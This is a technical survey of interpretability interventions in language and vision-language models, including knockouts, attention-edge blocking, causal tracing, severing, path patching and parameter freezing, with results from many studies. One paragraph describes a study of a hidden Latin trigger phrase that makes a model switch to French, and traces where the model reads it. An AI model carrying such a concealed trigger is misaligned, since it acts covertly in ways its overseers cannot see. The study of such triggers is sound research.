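Vision-language models offer more positions to compare, because each region of an image has its own tokens. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 3,500 questions about photographs. They zeroed the feed-forward output one layer at a time, rather than over a band, either at the tokens of the relevant object or at the position where the model answers. They recorded the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer.

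The main statistic is Cohen's d, which gives the difference between two group means in standard deviations. A negative value means the knockout did more damage on questions that the intact model got wrong. For questions that check a property or relation, such as "Is the boy holding the stick?", d was −0.71 at the answer position and −0.49 at the object. For questions about whether something is present, the difference was larger at the object (−0.66) than at the answer position (−0.27).

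As a control, Gupta and colleagues repeated the knockout at text positions between the image and the answer, and found no significant values of d. For questions about an attribute, such as the colour of a cart, the knockout at the answer position lowered log-probability by 1.77, while the reductions at all 13 intermediate positions added up to 1.08. The general damage from deleting a feed-forward output somewhere in the text therefore doesn't fully explain the effect at the answer position.

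The results differed on a second dataset, in which each question asks about one spatial relation between two objects. Knockouts at the object positions had significant values of d in four of seven relation categories, while those at the answer position had none. Testing only the answer position would have suggested that feed-forward computation has no connection with the model's spatial errors.

Cohen's d here measures how differently a knockout affects right and wrong answers, not how much the model needs the component. For questions that first narrow down a set of objects by an attribute, removing the feed-forward output at the answer position caused a drop of 1.44 when the model had been right and 1.46 when it had been wrong. Both drops were large, but d was close to zero because they were nearly equal. A null result therefore does not show that the component is dispensable. Since Gupta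 and colleagues removed one layer at a time, self-repair may also have hidden some effects.

### Removing one type from layer k to the end

In another version of the experiment, the researcher removes one component type from layer k through the last layer, usually at every position, and reads the model's output. Later sublayers of the same type then can't compensate for the removal, although those of the other type still can. For a probe at a middle layer, this gives the same result as ending the band at the probe, because layers above the probe can't affect it.

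This design comes from research on whether models need attention in their upper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, skipped attention from layer k upwards in several 32-layer models. In some cases, skipping it in roughly the top 30 per cent of layers did little harm. Llama 2 7B answered questions about a given paragraph as well as before when the skipping began around layer 27, but two other models did worse than before wherever it began. On single-digit addition and subtraction, a model specialised in mathematics fell to chance at every starting layer.

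Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that the lower layers gather information from other tokens and the upper layers mostly process it. They tested this by replacing the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models still answered "Rome" when the swap was made in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when it was made lower down. The arithmetic results suggest that the gathering phase can last much longer when the answer depends on every token.

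Research on pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, points the same way. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, cite these average accuracies from earlier work by He and colleagues:

| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| Llama | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

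He and colleagues pick the layers whose outputs are most similar to their inputs, so the eight layers need not be consecutive. The comparison shows how much a model can lose when the least important layers of each type are removed, which is a milder test than removing a fixed band. Accuracy can also miss damage. In experiments on five models, Tropeano and colleagues found that removing attention layers often made a model's confidence a worse guide to its correctness, even where accuracy held up.

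A different readout can reverse which of the two component types matters more. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) studied models that turn a document into a single vector for search. Models that take this vector from the last token could no longer tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones after losing attention layers, but they largely still could after losing feed-forward layers instead. Models that average the vectors of all tokens tolerated the loss of attention better. The paper attributes this to attention having to collect the whole document at the last token. A concept probe at the last token of a prompt reads the same kind of vector, so it may depend on attention even if question-answering accuracy survives without attention.

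Nishikawa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two types. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with parallel sublayers, they removed either all attention outputs or all feed-forward outputs from layer k to the end. They then looked up the rank of the token that the intact model had preferred. A rank of 1 means that it was still the favourite. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", with layers counted from 0, the ranks were:

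| First layer removed (k) | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 7 | 68 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of output token depends more directly on the feed-forward sublayers. The table supports this only when removal starts in the early layers. Removing either type does about equal damage when removal starts at layer 6 or 8, and removing attention does more damage when it starts at layers 10 to 16. The largest contrast, in which the preferred token falls to rank 346 without attention and 29,138 without feed-forward sublayers, depends almost entirely on the first layer. If the model keeps its first feed-forward sublayer and loses the other 23, the preferred token falls only to rank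 29.

The probabilities can also change greatly while a token still ranks high. Removing the feed-forward sublayers starting at layer 12 left the preferred token at rank 2 but changed the entropy of the output by 5.03. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Removing attention starting at the same layer changed it by only 0.56. Removing the feed-forward sublayers changed entropy more than removing attention did at every starting layer in the table except layer 0.

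The curve over k is also difficult to interpret as the effect of depth alone. Starting at layer 0 removes 24 sublayers and starting at layer 23 removes one, so recovery at higher values of k is partly due to removing fewer sublayers. A sliding band of fixed width avoids this problem over most of the network.

In a separate test, Nishikawa and colleagues removed attention at every position except the last, and read the model's next-token prediction at two words inside another prompt. At "recognition", the change in entropy was 7.77 when removal began at layer 1 and 0.53 when it began at layer 12. At "symbolic", it was 1.01 at layer 1 and 2.37 at layer 12. Even within one prompt, then, there was no common depth after which attention was no longer needed. The numerical results cover only two prompts and one small model, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence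 for a general division of labour between attention and feed-forward sublayers.

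## Blocking attention between token positions

Zeroing an attention output tests whether a position needs attention in a band of layers, but it doesn't show which positions the information came from. Attention-edge knockout shows this by blocking attention from position i to a chosen position j while the rest of the sublayer runs normally. Geva and colleagues used it on the same factual prompts as their sublayer knockouts, and later studies have applied it to images and audio.

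### Masking and renormalisation

Each attention head computes a score s(i, j) for how strongly position i should attend to position j. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight of j for i = exp(s(i, j) + M(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k) + M(i, k)), summed over all positions k

The mask entry M(i, j) is 0 if position i may read position j and −∞ if j comes later, which gives j a weight of exp(−∞) = 0. To block an edge, the researcher sets M(i, j) to −∞ in every head of every layer in the band. The rest of the experiment works like a sublayer knockout.

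The weights still sum to one after the block. If j had the weight p, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Suppose that one head at "was" in "She hated the film. It was" reads only three positions, and that the vectors it reads there have these invented scores along a probe's direction:

| Position | Score of vector read | Weight | Contribution | Weight after blocking "hated" | Contribution after blocking |
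|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hated" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "film" | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "was" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The block removes the 2.0 that "hated" contributed, but it also renormalises the remaining attention weights, which doubles the contribution from "was" to 0.4. The head's score therefore falls by 1.8. Zeroing the head's output would lower the score by 2.2, because that also removes the 0.2 that "was" originally contributed by attending to itself. Edge blocking thus tests transport from one position to another, while zeroing also removes attention's effect on a position's own vector.

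This side effect is largest when the blocked position has a large weight. If the first token has a weight of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, blocking the first token multiplies the other weights by five. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of a prompt, whatever it was, substantially lowered the probability of the answer. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in GPT-2 but not in Mamba models. Mamba has no softmax, so blocking sets one entry to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This fits the idea that renormalisation causes part of the damage, although the architectures differ in many other ways.

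### What reaches the end of a factual prompt

Geva and colleagues blocked the last position of prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" from attending to the subject tokens or, in a separate test, to the remaining tokens, which express the relation. They blocked attention across bands of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 layers in GPT-J, and measured the relative fall in the probability of the model's answer.

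Blocking attention to the subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops in lower layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later. Word order doesn't explain this sequence, because subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or after the relation.

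The order of the drops across layers is more reliable than their sizes. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20 per cent to less than 5. Both peaks remained at different layers. The order also held for most band widths from 1 to 21 layers. The exception was GPT-2 XL with a band of one layer, where blocking the relation had no significant effect, perhaps because the last position reads the relation at several layers and does not depend on any one of them.

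Edge blocking also strengthens the evidence that attention extracts the answer at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, some attention output ranked the answer first in 68.2 per cent of queries. This share fell to 30.2 per cent when the last position could not attend to the subject tokens, and to 31.5 per cent when it could not attend to the other tokens. It was 44.4 per cent when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token.

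Endy and colleagues repeated the edge test on 672 prompts that all their main models answered correctly. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 and in both versions of Mamba. GPT-2 depended on the relation in very early layers, while Mamba depended on it in later ones. Llama 3 and Mistral, which are also transformers, followed the GPT-2 pattern. A nine-layer band covered 37.5 per cent of the layers in the smallest models and damaged them far more than the larger ones, so Endy and colleagues recommend narrower bands for the smallest models.

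Endy and colleagues found that, in Mamba-1, blocking the edge from the last token to itself over the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They leave this unexplained, but it means that a change in probability doesn't directly measure how much information an edge carried.

### Reapplying probes after a block

The answer's probability shows whether an edge affects the output. To test whether the edge also affects how well a concept can be read from the model's activations, one can block it and apply probes trained on the intact model. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) did this in *From Drop-off to Recovery* with multimodal models, which convert an image into a grid of tokens and feed them to a language model. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict what each image patch shows, such as a wall or a floor. The probes' performance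 dropped at the adapter, a small network that converts the image features into the language model's input format, and then recovered over the language model's layers.

The recovery could come from attention between patches or from processing within each patch's position. To test which, Wu and colleagues selected images in which the model confused two classes, for example by labelling patches of ceiling as sky. They blocked every image token from attending to the patches labelled as sky, at every layer, and reapplied the same probes. The errors disappeared at earlier layers than without blocking. When they instead blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled as ceiling, more errors remained in the middle and late layers.

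General damage from blocking can't easily explain both results, because they go in opposite directions. The results are good evidence that patches influence each other's class through attention, but weaker evidence about where this happens, since Wu and colleagues blocked all layers at once and compared segmentation maps for images chosen because they contained these errors. Their formula also stops the blocked patches from attending to themselves, so the test doesn't isolate the movement of information between patches. Because the probes stay fixed, a class that remains in the activations in a new form would count as lost.

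Adding attention edges gave a consistent result. In an ordinary language model, the first image patch can't attend to any other patch. Wu and colleagues trained a model whose image tokens could attend to each other in both directions, and its accuracy at that patch was 14.35 percentage points higher. The gain shrank over later patches. This evidence is less direct than a knockout because it compares two separately trained models.

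### Leaks through relay tokens

Blocking attention from one position to another stops only the direct transfer of information. If "was" cannot attend to "hated", information from "hated" may still reach "film" at layer 3 and pass from there to "was" at layer 8. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found such a relay for the information that makes a verb singular or plural. Blocking the verb's position from attending to the word that carries the number lowered performance by only about 10 per cent, but blocking all positions from attending to that word had a much larger effect.

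In vision-language models the relay can carry nearly everything. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, studied questions about one image that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly when it saw only that image. Adding five irrelevant images made it fail on 2,323 of them, while 4,118 stayed correct. Huynh and colleagues then blocked different sets of edges in layers 9 to 17 of 28:

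| Information blocked | Failures repaired (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to the answer position | 3 | 2 |
| Irrelevant images to all text | 47 | 5 |
| Irrelevant images to everything | 56 | 5 |
| All earlier tokens to every image | 10 | 57 |

Most of the interference from the irrelevant images reaches the answer position through the text tokens in between, so testing the direct edge alone would show hardly any. Measuring whether a block repairs the model's answers also has an advantage over measuring damage, since a block that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to repair them.

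Two routes can also substitute for each other. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model had to read a letter from an image and give its answer after a colon. The model kept 96.4 per cent of its answers when the tokens leading up to the colon could not attend to the image, but only 2.6 per cent when 32 attention heads at the colon could not attend to it either. If blocking a route has no effect, the model can therefore manage without that route, but it may still use it when nothing is blocked.

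Experimenters can also easily overlook tokens that relay information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked each stage of the route from the image through the text to the last token. Blocking the image-to-text stage caused large drops, but blocking the text-to-last-token stage caused much smaller ones. The paper suggests that special formatting tokens in the prompt, which it had left unblocked, may have carried the information instead.

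These leaks affect how to interpret the experiment in Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They cut the answer position's attention edges at all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes-or-no items. With the question after the image, cutting the edges to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532, and cutting the edges to the image did not change it. With the question first, cutting the edges to the image lowered accuracy by 0.096, and cutting the edges to the question had no significant effect. Blocking random spans of the same size made almost no difference in either order. Abhinandan and colleagues state that the experiment isolates what the answer position reads directly, not everything it can access. When the question came after the image, the model may still have used the image, because the question tokens could attend to it and pass on what they found.

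For a probe at "was", the remedy is to block every later position from attending to "hated" over a limited band of layers. Blocking at all layers would give the two film prompts identical scores at "was" in any transformer, so the result would reveal nothing about this one. Comparing the banded block with separate blocks on the direct edge and on each stage of the relay shows which route matters. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) does this for audio models, with sliding bands over three sets of edges: audio to prompt, audio to answer, and prompt to answer. It mostly uses items that the intact model solves reliably, since the effect of a block on an answer that was already wrong is hard to interpret.

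### Leaks from earlier layers

Information can also move between positions before the first blocked layer. If attention copies the sentiment of "hated" to the position of "was" at layer 6, the residual stream there may retain it, and blocking attention from layer 10 to layer 18 is too late to prevent the transfer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem and block several layers at once partly to reduce it.

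Cumulative blocking extends the band of blocked layers from either end of the network. Forward blocking closes the attention edges from the first layer up to layer k, and reverse blocking closes them from layer k to the last layer. If forward blocking removes an effect after a few layers, the effect needs attention in those early layers, and attention in later layers can't replace it. If reverse blocking leaves the effect intact until the band reaches those same layers, attention in the early layers is enough to produce the effect.

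*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested forward and reverse blocking on an artificial input, a single vector optimised until Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a whole passage from it. Placing this vector in front of the original passage lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from 61.9 to about 40 per cent. Forward blocking of attention to the vector, which starts at the first layer, restored normal accuracy after covering only the first several of the 32 layers. Reverse blocking, which starts at the last layer, left accuracy near the reduced level until it reached the early layers. Two smaller models showed the same asymmetry.

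The vector received the most attention in late layers, but blocking attention to it in any one of those layers made hardly any difference, so relying on attention weights would have identified the wrong layers. However, the cumulative curves show when the harmful information leaves the vector, not when it reaches the final position. Tarasov and colleagues blocked all positions from attending to the vector, so other tokens could have picked up the information early and passed it on much later.

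*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and also found that the last position reads from earlier positions in early layers. The study used a hidden trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, then restored the last position's vector to its intact value at one layer at a time. Restoring it at later layers brought back more of the preference for French, with most of the rise between layers 3 and 7. The last position therefore seems to read the trigger in those layers, and blocking its attention to the trigger only in later layers would probably come too late. However, probes for French gave triggered prompts a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers. If an edge knockout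 had used such a probe as its readout, it could hardly have lowered the probability in those layers, even though the signal was present and the model later acted on it.

### Isolating one vector with iLens

Edge blocking can also test what information a single vector contains. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes the vector at one position and layer, then runs the remaining layers with a mask that lets the position attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is therefore 1, and each attention sublayer just applies its matrices to the position's own normalised vector. The feed-forward sublayers run as usual, and the model's output map then ranks the vocabulary. Other positions cannot add anything after the chosen layer, so the prompt affects the ranking only through that vector. By default, *iLens* also scales down the sublayer outputs in the last fifth of the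 layers, because these outputs tend to turn the vector towards predicting the next token.

One task is to find "Mars" in the activations for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", which never names the planet. Over five text tasks and 18 language models, iLens placed the concept among the ten highest-ranked tokens in 24.5 per cent of cases on average across layers, compared with 16.8 per cent for J-Lens, a linear readout that approximates the effect of the later layers. For image tokens in 14 models, the figures were 56.6 and 31.2 per cent. J-Lens did better in some cases, such as the unnamed-planet task in OLMo3-7B, where it reached 18.4 per cent and iLens 12.3 per cent.

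A hit doesn't show that an earlier sublayer had already written the concept, because the remaining feed-forward sublayers may retrieve "Mars" from a vector that contains only the description of the planet. A miss is also ambiguous, since a position that attends only to itself may produce activations unlike those of a normal run.

The method also shows how much zeroing attention can remove besides the movement of information between positions. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues suppressed the attention outputs within the isolated run, they generally recovered fewer concepts. Nothing could move between positions in that run, so the loss must come from removing what the attention sublayers do with the position's own vector.

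## Freezing a component at a recorded value

Zeroing attention removes both what attention wrote and whatever later components would have made from it, so the drop in a probe score combines the two losses. To separate them, the researcher freezes a component by recording its output in one run and inserting it in another, so that the component can't respond to the intervention.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

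Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They took it from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to trace how a treatment works. In one of their examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator, and a direct effect through everything else. In a language model, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole sublayer.

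Let Y(r, m) be the readout when the mediator has the value recorded in run m and the rest of the network runs under condition r. If the intervention is an ablation, there are three drops to measure:

total effect = Y(intact, intact) − Y(ablated, ablated)

direct effect = Y(intact, intact) − Y(ablated, intact)

indirect effect = Y(intact, intact) − Y(intact, ablated)

In the worked example of a sublayer knockout, the embedding had a score of 0.5, attention added 1, and the feed-forward sublayer added three times what attention wrote. Zeroing attention lowered the score by 4.0. With the feed-forward sublayer as the mediator, the four combinations are:

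| Attention | Feed-forward output | Score | Drop | Effect of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 4.5 | | |
| Zeroed | 0, free to respond | 0.5 | 4.0 | Total |
| Zeroed | 3, frozen at its intact value | 3.5 | 1.0 | Direct |
| Intact | 0, frozen at its ablated value | 1.5 | 3.0 | Indirect |

Zeroing attention causes a drop of only 1.0 when the feed-forward output is frozen at its clean value. The other 3.0 of the drop seen without freezing passed through the feed-forward sublayer.

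The direct effect of 1.0 is also attention's term in the additive split of the probe score. The two match for any probe on the raw residual stream, because when every later sublayer up to layer L repeats its intact output, removing a(l) subtracts exactly a(l) from the sum and lowers the score by w · a(l). The additive split therefore gives the direct effects without any intervention. A knockout gives the total effect, and freezing one later component at a time can show which of them accounts for the difference between the total and direct effects. Freezing also prevents self-repair by the frozen components.

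Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose that another sublayer, above the two in the table, adds 2 whenever the score it receives is greater than 4. The intact score is now 6.5, and zeroing attention lowers it to 0.5, a total effect of 6.0. With the feed-forward output frozen at 3, zeroing attention lowers the score to 3.5, a direct effect of 3.0. With attention intact and the feed-forward output frozen at 0, the score is 1.5, an indirect effect of 5.0. The two effects add up to 8.0 instead of 6.0 because either change alone removes the extra 2, so the sum counts it twice.

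Vig and colleagues measured direct and indirect effects for gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the direct effect, they made this change but held a mediator at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but gave the mediator its value for "man". The two effects added up to approximately the total effect of changing the word, which Vig and colleagues call surprising in a nonlinear model. This may not hold for another model or concept, but it is easy to check by measuring all three effects.

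### Severing in causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used freezing to find out which sublayers GPT-2 XL needs to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts a prompt and then restores one internal state at a time. They used 1,000 prompts for facts the model knew, similar to "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The full experiment has four kinds of run:

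1. Clean run: the model processes the prompt, and the researchers record its internal states. The correct answer has an average probability of 27.0 per cent.
2. Corrupted run: the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They repeat this with ten noise samples per prompt. The probability falls to 8.47 per cent, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.
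3. Restored run: the noise stays, but the researchers put the clean vector back at one position and one layer. Everything after it runs as usual. The rise in probability over the corrupted run is the indirect effect of that vector.
4. Severed run: the researchers restore the same vector but hold the feed-forward outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. In a separate version, they do this to the attention outputs.

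Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had its largest average effect at layer 15, a rise of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix lists the restored probability there as 15.0 per cent, which would be a rise of only about 6.5 points.) Restoring the output of a single sublayer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, the rise peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.

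Severing then tests what the restored vector needs in order to have its effect. If the researchers restore the vector at layer l, the stream at the same position in a later layer L is

feed-forward severed: x(L) = x_clean(l) + Σ a′(k) + Σ m_corrupted(k)

attention severed: x(L) = x_clean(l) + Σ a_corrupted(k) + Σ m′(k)

with k running from l+1 to L. The primes again mark outputs that the model computes from the altered input.

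When Meng and colleagues severed the feed-forward sublayers, restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring it in higher layers helped almost as much as before. A clean vector from a low layer seems to identify the subject but not yet contain the information that leads to "Seattle", which the middle feed-forward sublayers must add. A vector from a higher layer already contains that information. Probing could show that an attribute becomes readable over these layers, but not that this depends on feed-forward computation.

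Some cases differ from the average. In a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric, restoring the vector at "Mitsubishi" was decisive, while restoring the one at "Electric" had little effect. An experiment that severs components only at the subject's last token would miss the computation in such cases.

Severing attention produced no similar transition between low and high layers, but this is weaker evidence against attention than it might seem. Suppose "Space" and "Needle" are one token each, and the researchers restore the vector at "Needle" in layer 3. "Space" stays corrupted because restoring a later position can't change an earlier one. Any attention sublayer above layer 3 that reads "Space" therefore gets the same corrupted vector whether or not the researchers sever attention. Its output at "Needle" can differ between the two runs only because the restored vector changes the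 attention weights at "Needle" and what "Needle" reads from its own position. Anything attention moved from "Space" to "Needle" up to layer 3 is already in the restored vector. The test can thus detect what later attention does with the restored vector, but it can't show whether attention was needed to combine the tokens into a name.

This probably explains a result for GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, which the paper attributes to the model recognising a name made of several tokens. Yet severing attention suggested that attention was not an important mediator. Both findings can hold if early attention assembles the name and feed-forward sublayers then retrieve the facts about it. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) also describes the procedure, which it calls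 "severed causal tracing", as a way to separate the two sublayer types.

These studies measure the probability of the answer, but a probe score also works. If the researcher restores x(l) and freezes both types of sublayer above it at their corrupted values, every later term in the sum matches the corrupted run. The score at layer L then rises by exactly w · (x_clean(l) − x_corrupted(l)), which is what the stream retains along the probe's direction. Unfreezing one type of sublayer shows how much that type adds or removes. Probing at successive layers can't separate these contributions.

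### Freezing attention weights but not values

A less drastic option is to freeze only the attention weights. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) describe a version called pattern-preserving ablation in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They record all attention weights in an intact run, then remove one head's output in a second run while making the remaining heads use the recorded weights. Later heads still receive altered vectors, so what they copy can change, but the positions they copy from can't.

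In the film example, one could remove the feed-forward outputs at "hated" and measure the probe score at "was". The score might fall because "hated" no longer holds the sentiment, or because "was" no longer attends to "hated". To tell which, one can repeat the removal with the attention weights frozen at their recorded values. If the score no longer falls, the removal had mainly changed which tokens later heads attended to. If it falls by the same amount, the lost information was in the vectors those heads copied.

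Freezing the attention weights also simplifies the mathematics, because each head's output is then linear in the vectors it reads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a model without feed-forward sublayers, a pattern-preserving ablation is therefore equivalent to subtracting from the output scores every term that involves the head, apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation. Feed-forward sublayers break this equivalence. For example, a feed-forward sublayer may need input from only one of two heads, so removing either head has little effect but removing both has a large one. Removing a head that does nothing useful may also shift the inputs of feed-forward neurons enough to disrupt them.

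However, freezing attention weights hides any contribution a component makes by directing attention. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the earlier A, and makes the model more likely to output B again. This depends on an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it. If one removes that earlier head but freezes all attention weights, the induction head still attends to B and can still copy it, so the earlier head would seem unimportant even though the mechanism depends on it.

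This problem doesn't always affect the results. Aoyama and Wilcox removed attention heads one at a time and measured how well the model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. Full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results. Their measure concerns general word prediction, though, so the two methods could still differ for a concept that depends on one precise lookup.

One can also change the attention weights and leave the rest of the prompt's computation alone. Vig and colleagues did this with sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. They kept the original pronoun but gave attention heads the weights recorded with a pronoun of the other gender. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing the weights of 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144. Many of the other 134 heads were active but reduced the effect.

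### Path patching

Freezing a whole component blocks every route through it. Path patching changes the input along chosen routes only. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method from pairs of attention heads to any set of paths from input to output. They illustrate it with a network that has two functions, f0 and f1, and a residual stream. Giving each path its own copy of the input x turns the computation into

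output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

When all four copies of the input are the same, this is equivalent to the original network. To test the path through f0 and then f1, the researcher replaces only x3 with a different input and measures how much the output changes.

In the worked example, path patching gives the same results as freezing if f0 is attention and f1 is the feed-forward sublayer. The patching uses a second prompt, for which attention writes nothing along the probe's direction. Using this prompt for x1 lowers the score by 1.0, which is the direct effect of attention. Using it for x3 lowers the score by 3.0, which is the effect through the feed-forward sublayer.

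The number of paths doubles with every sublayer. Even at a single position, the 96 sublayers of GPT-2 XL give 2⁹⁶ paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Researchers therefore test hypotheses about groups of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the original input on the paths they consider important and use another input on all the others. The result is the

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in readout) / (average change when no path counts as important)

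They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward sublayers and measured the model's prediction error on web text. One hypothesis was that what an induction head copies from a position depends only on the token there, read directly from its embedding. This explained 64.1 per cent of the heads' effect. The proportion rose to 86.2 per cent when they also allowed the first-layer heads to process that token at its own position. A similar change to the hypothesis about what the induction head searches for raised the proportion from 48.7 to 72.6 per cent.

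These increases can't come from moving information between positions, so they show how much attention's processing of a position's own vector can matter, at least in a small model where no feed-forward sublayer could process that vector instead.

### Freezing weights during training

Researchers also use "freezing" for a different intervention, keeping some of a model's parameters fixed during training. A sublayer with frozen parameters still computes a new output for every prompt and responds normally when another component changes.

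In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this kind of freezing on T5, a transformer with one stack of layers that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). They first trained it to translate sentences of an artificial language, then fine-tuned it on a task with the same grammar but different words. Across two tests of unfamiliar sentence structures, average accuracy was 71.9 per cent with the first stage of training and 18.7 per cent without it. When the first task used a different output grammar, accuracy was 16.0 per cent. The model had therefore learned something about the grammar that it could reuse with new words.

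To find where this knowledge was, An and colleagues removed each of the model's 432 attention heads in turn and chose the 36 that mattered most for the unfamiliar structures. They then repeated the fine-tuning with these heads' parameters frozen:

| Parameters frozen during fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.8 |
| 36 selected heads | 96.6 |
| 36 random heads | 92.9 |

Freezing improved accuracy, probably because it kept fine-tuning from overwriting what these heads had learned. An and colleagues also froze either the attention or the feed-forward sublayers in the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer, and concluded that attention held more of the grammar. The comparison with random heads is useful, but they selected the 36 heads on the same test examples they used to measure accuracy, which may inflate the gain. The experiment tests whether learned parameters are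 reusable, not whether information passes through attention while the model processes a prompt.

Aoyama and Wilcox's experiments illustrate the difference between intervening on a trained model while it runs and intervening on its training. During training, a language model's fit to human reading times improves, then starts to worsen around the time that specialised attention heads appear. Removing those heads one at a time from trained models gave mixed results. Adding a training penalty that discouraged the heads from forming reduced the decline. The penalty changes everything the model learns afterwards, as freezing parameters would, whereas a run-time ablation leaves that later learning in place.

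### Restoration, severing and zeroing in 17 models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied restoration, severing and zeroing to the same models. They tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model could complete correctly. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and LLaMA that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

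The restoration experiment followed the method of Meng and colleagues. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had large effects, which is the familiar pattern. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a large effect.

For severing, Choe and colleagues chose layers with the help of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if all layers have the same restoration effect and close to 1 if a single layer has nearly all of it. In both Qwen-based models, attention's effect was highly concentrated in layer 4. The coefficient measures concentration, not size, so a high value alone doesn't mean that attention matters more than the feed-forward sublayers. Severing the most concentrated layers reduced the restoration effect by these percentages:

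| Model | Feed-forward severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52 | 31.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40 | 10.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55 | 8.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60 | −0.14 |

By this measure, all four models depend mainly on feed-forward sublayers. Qwen looks much like LLaMA, although the two differed clearly under restoration.

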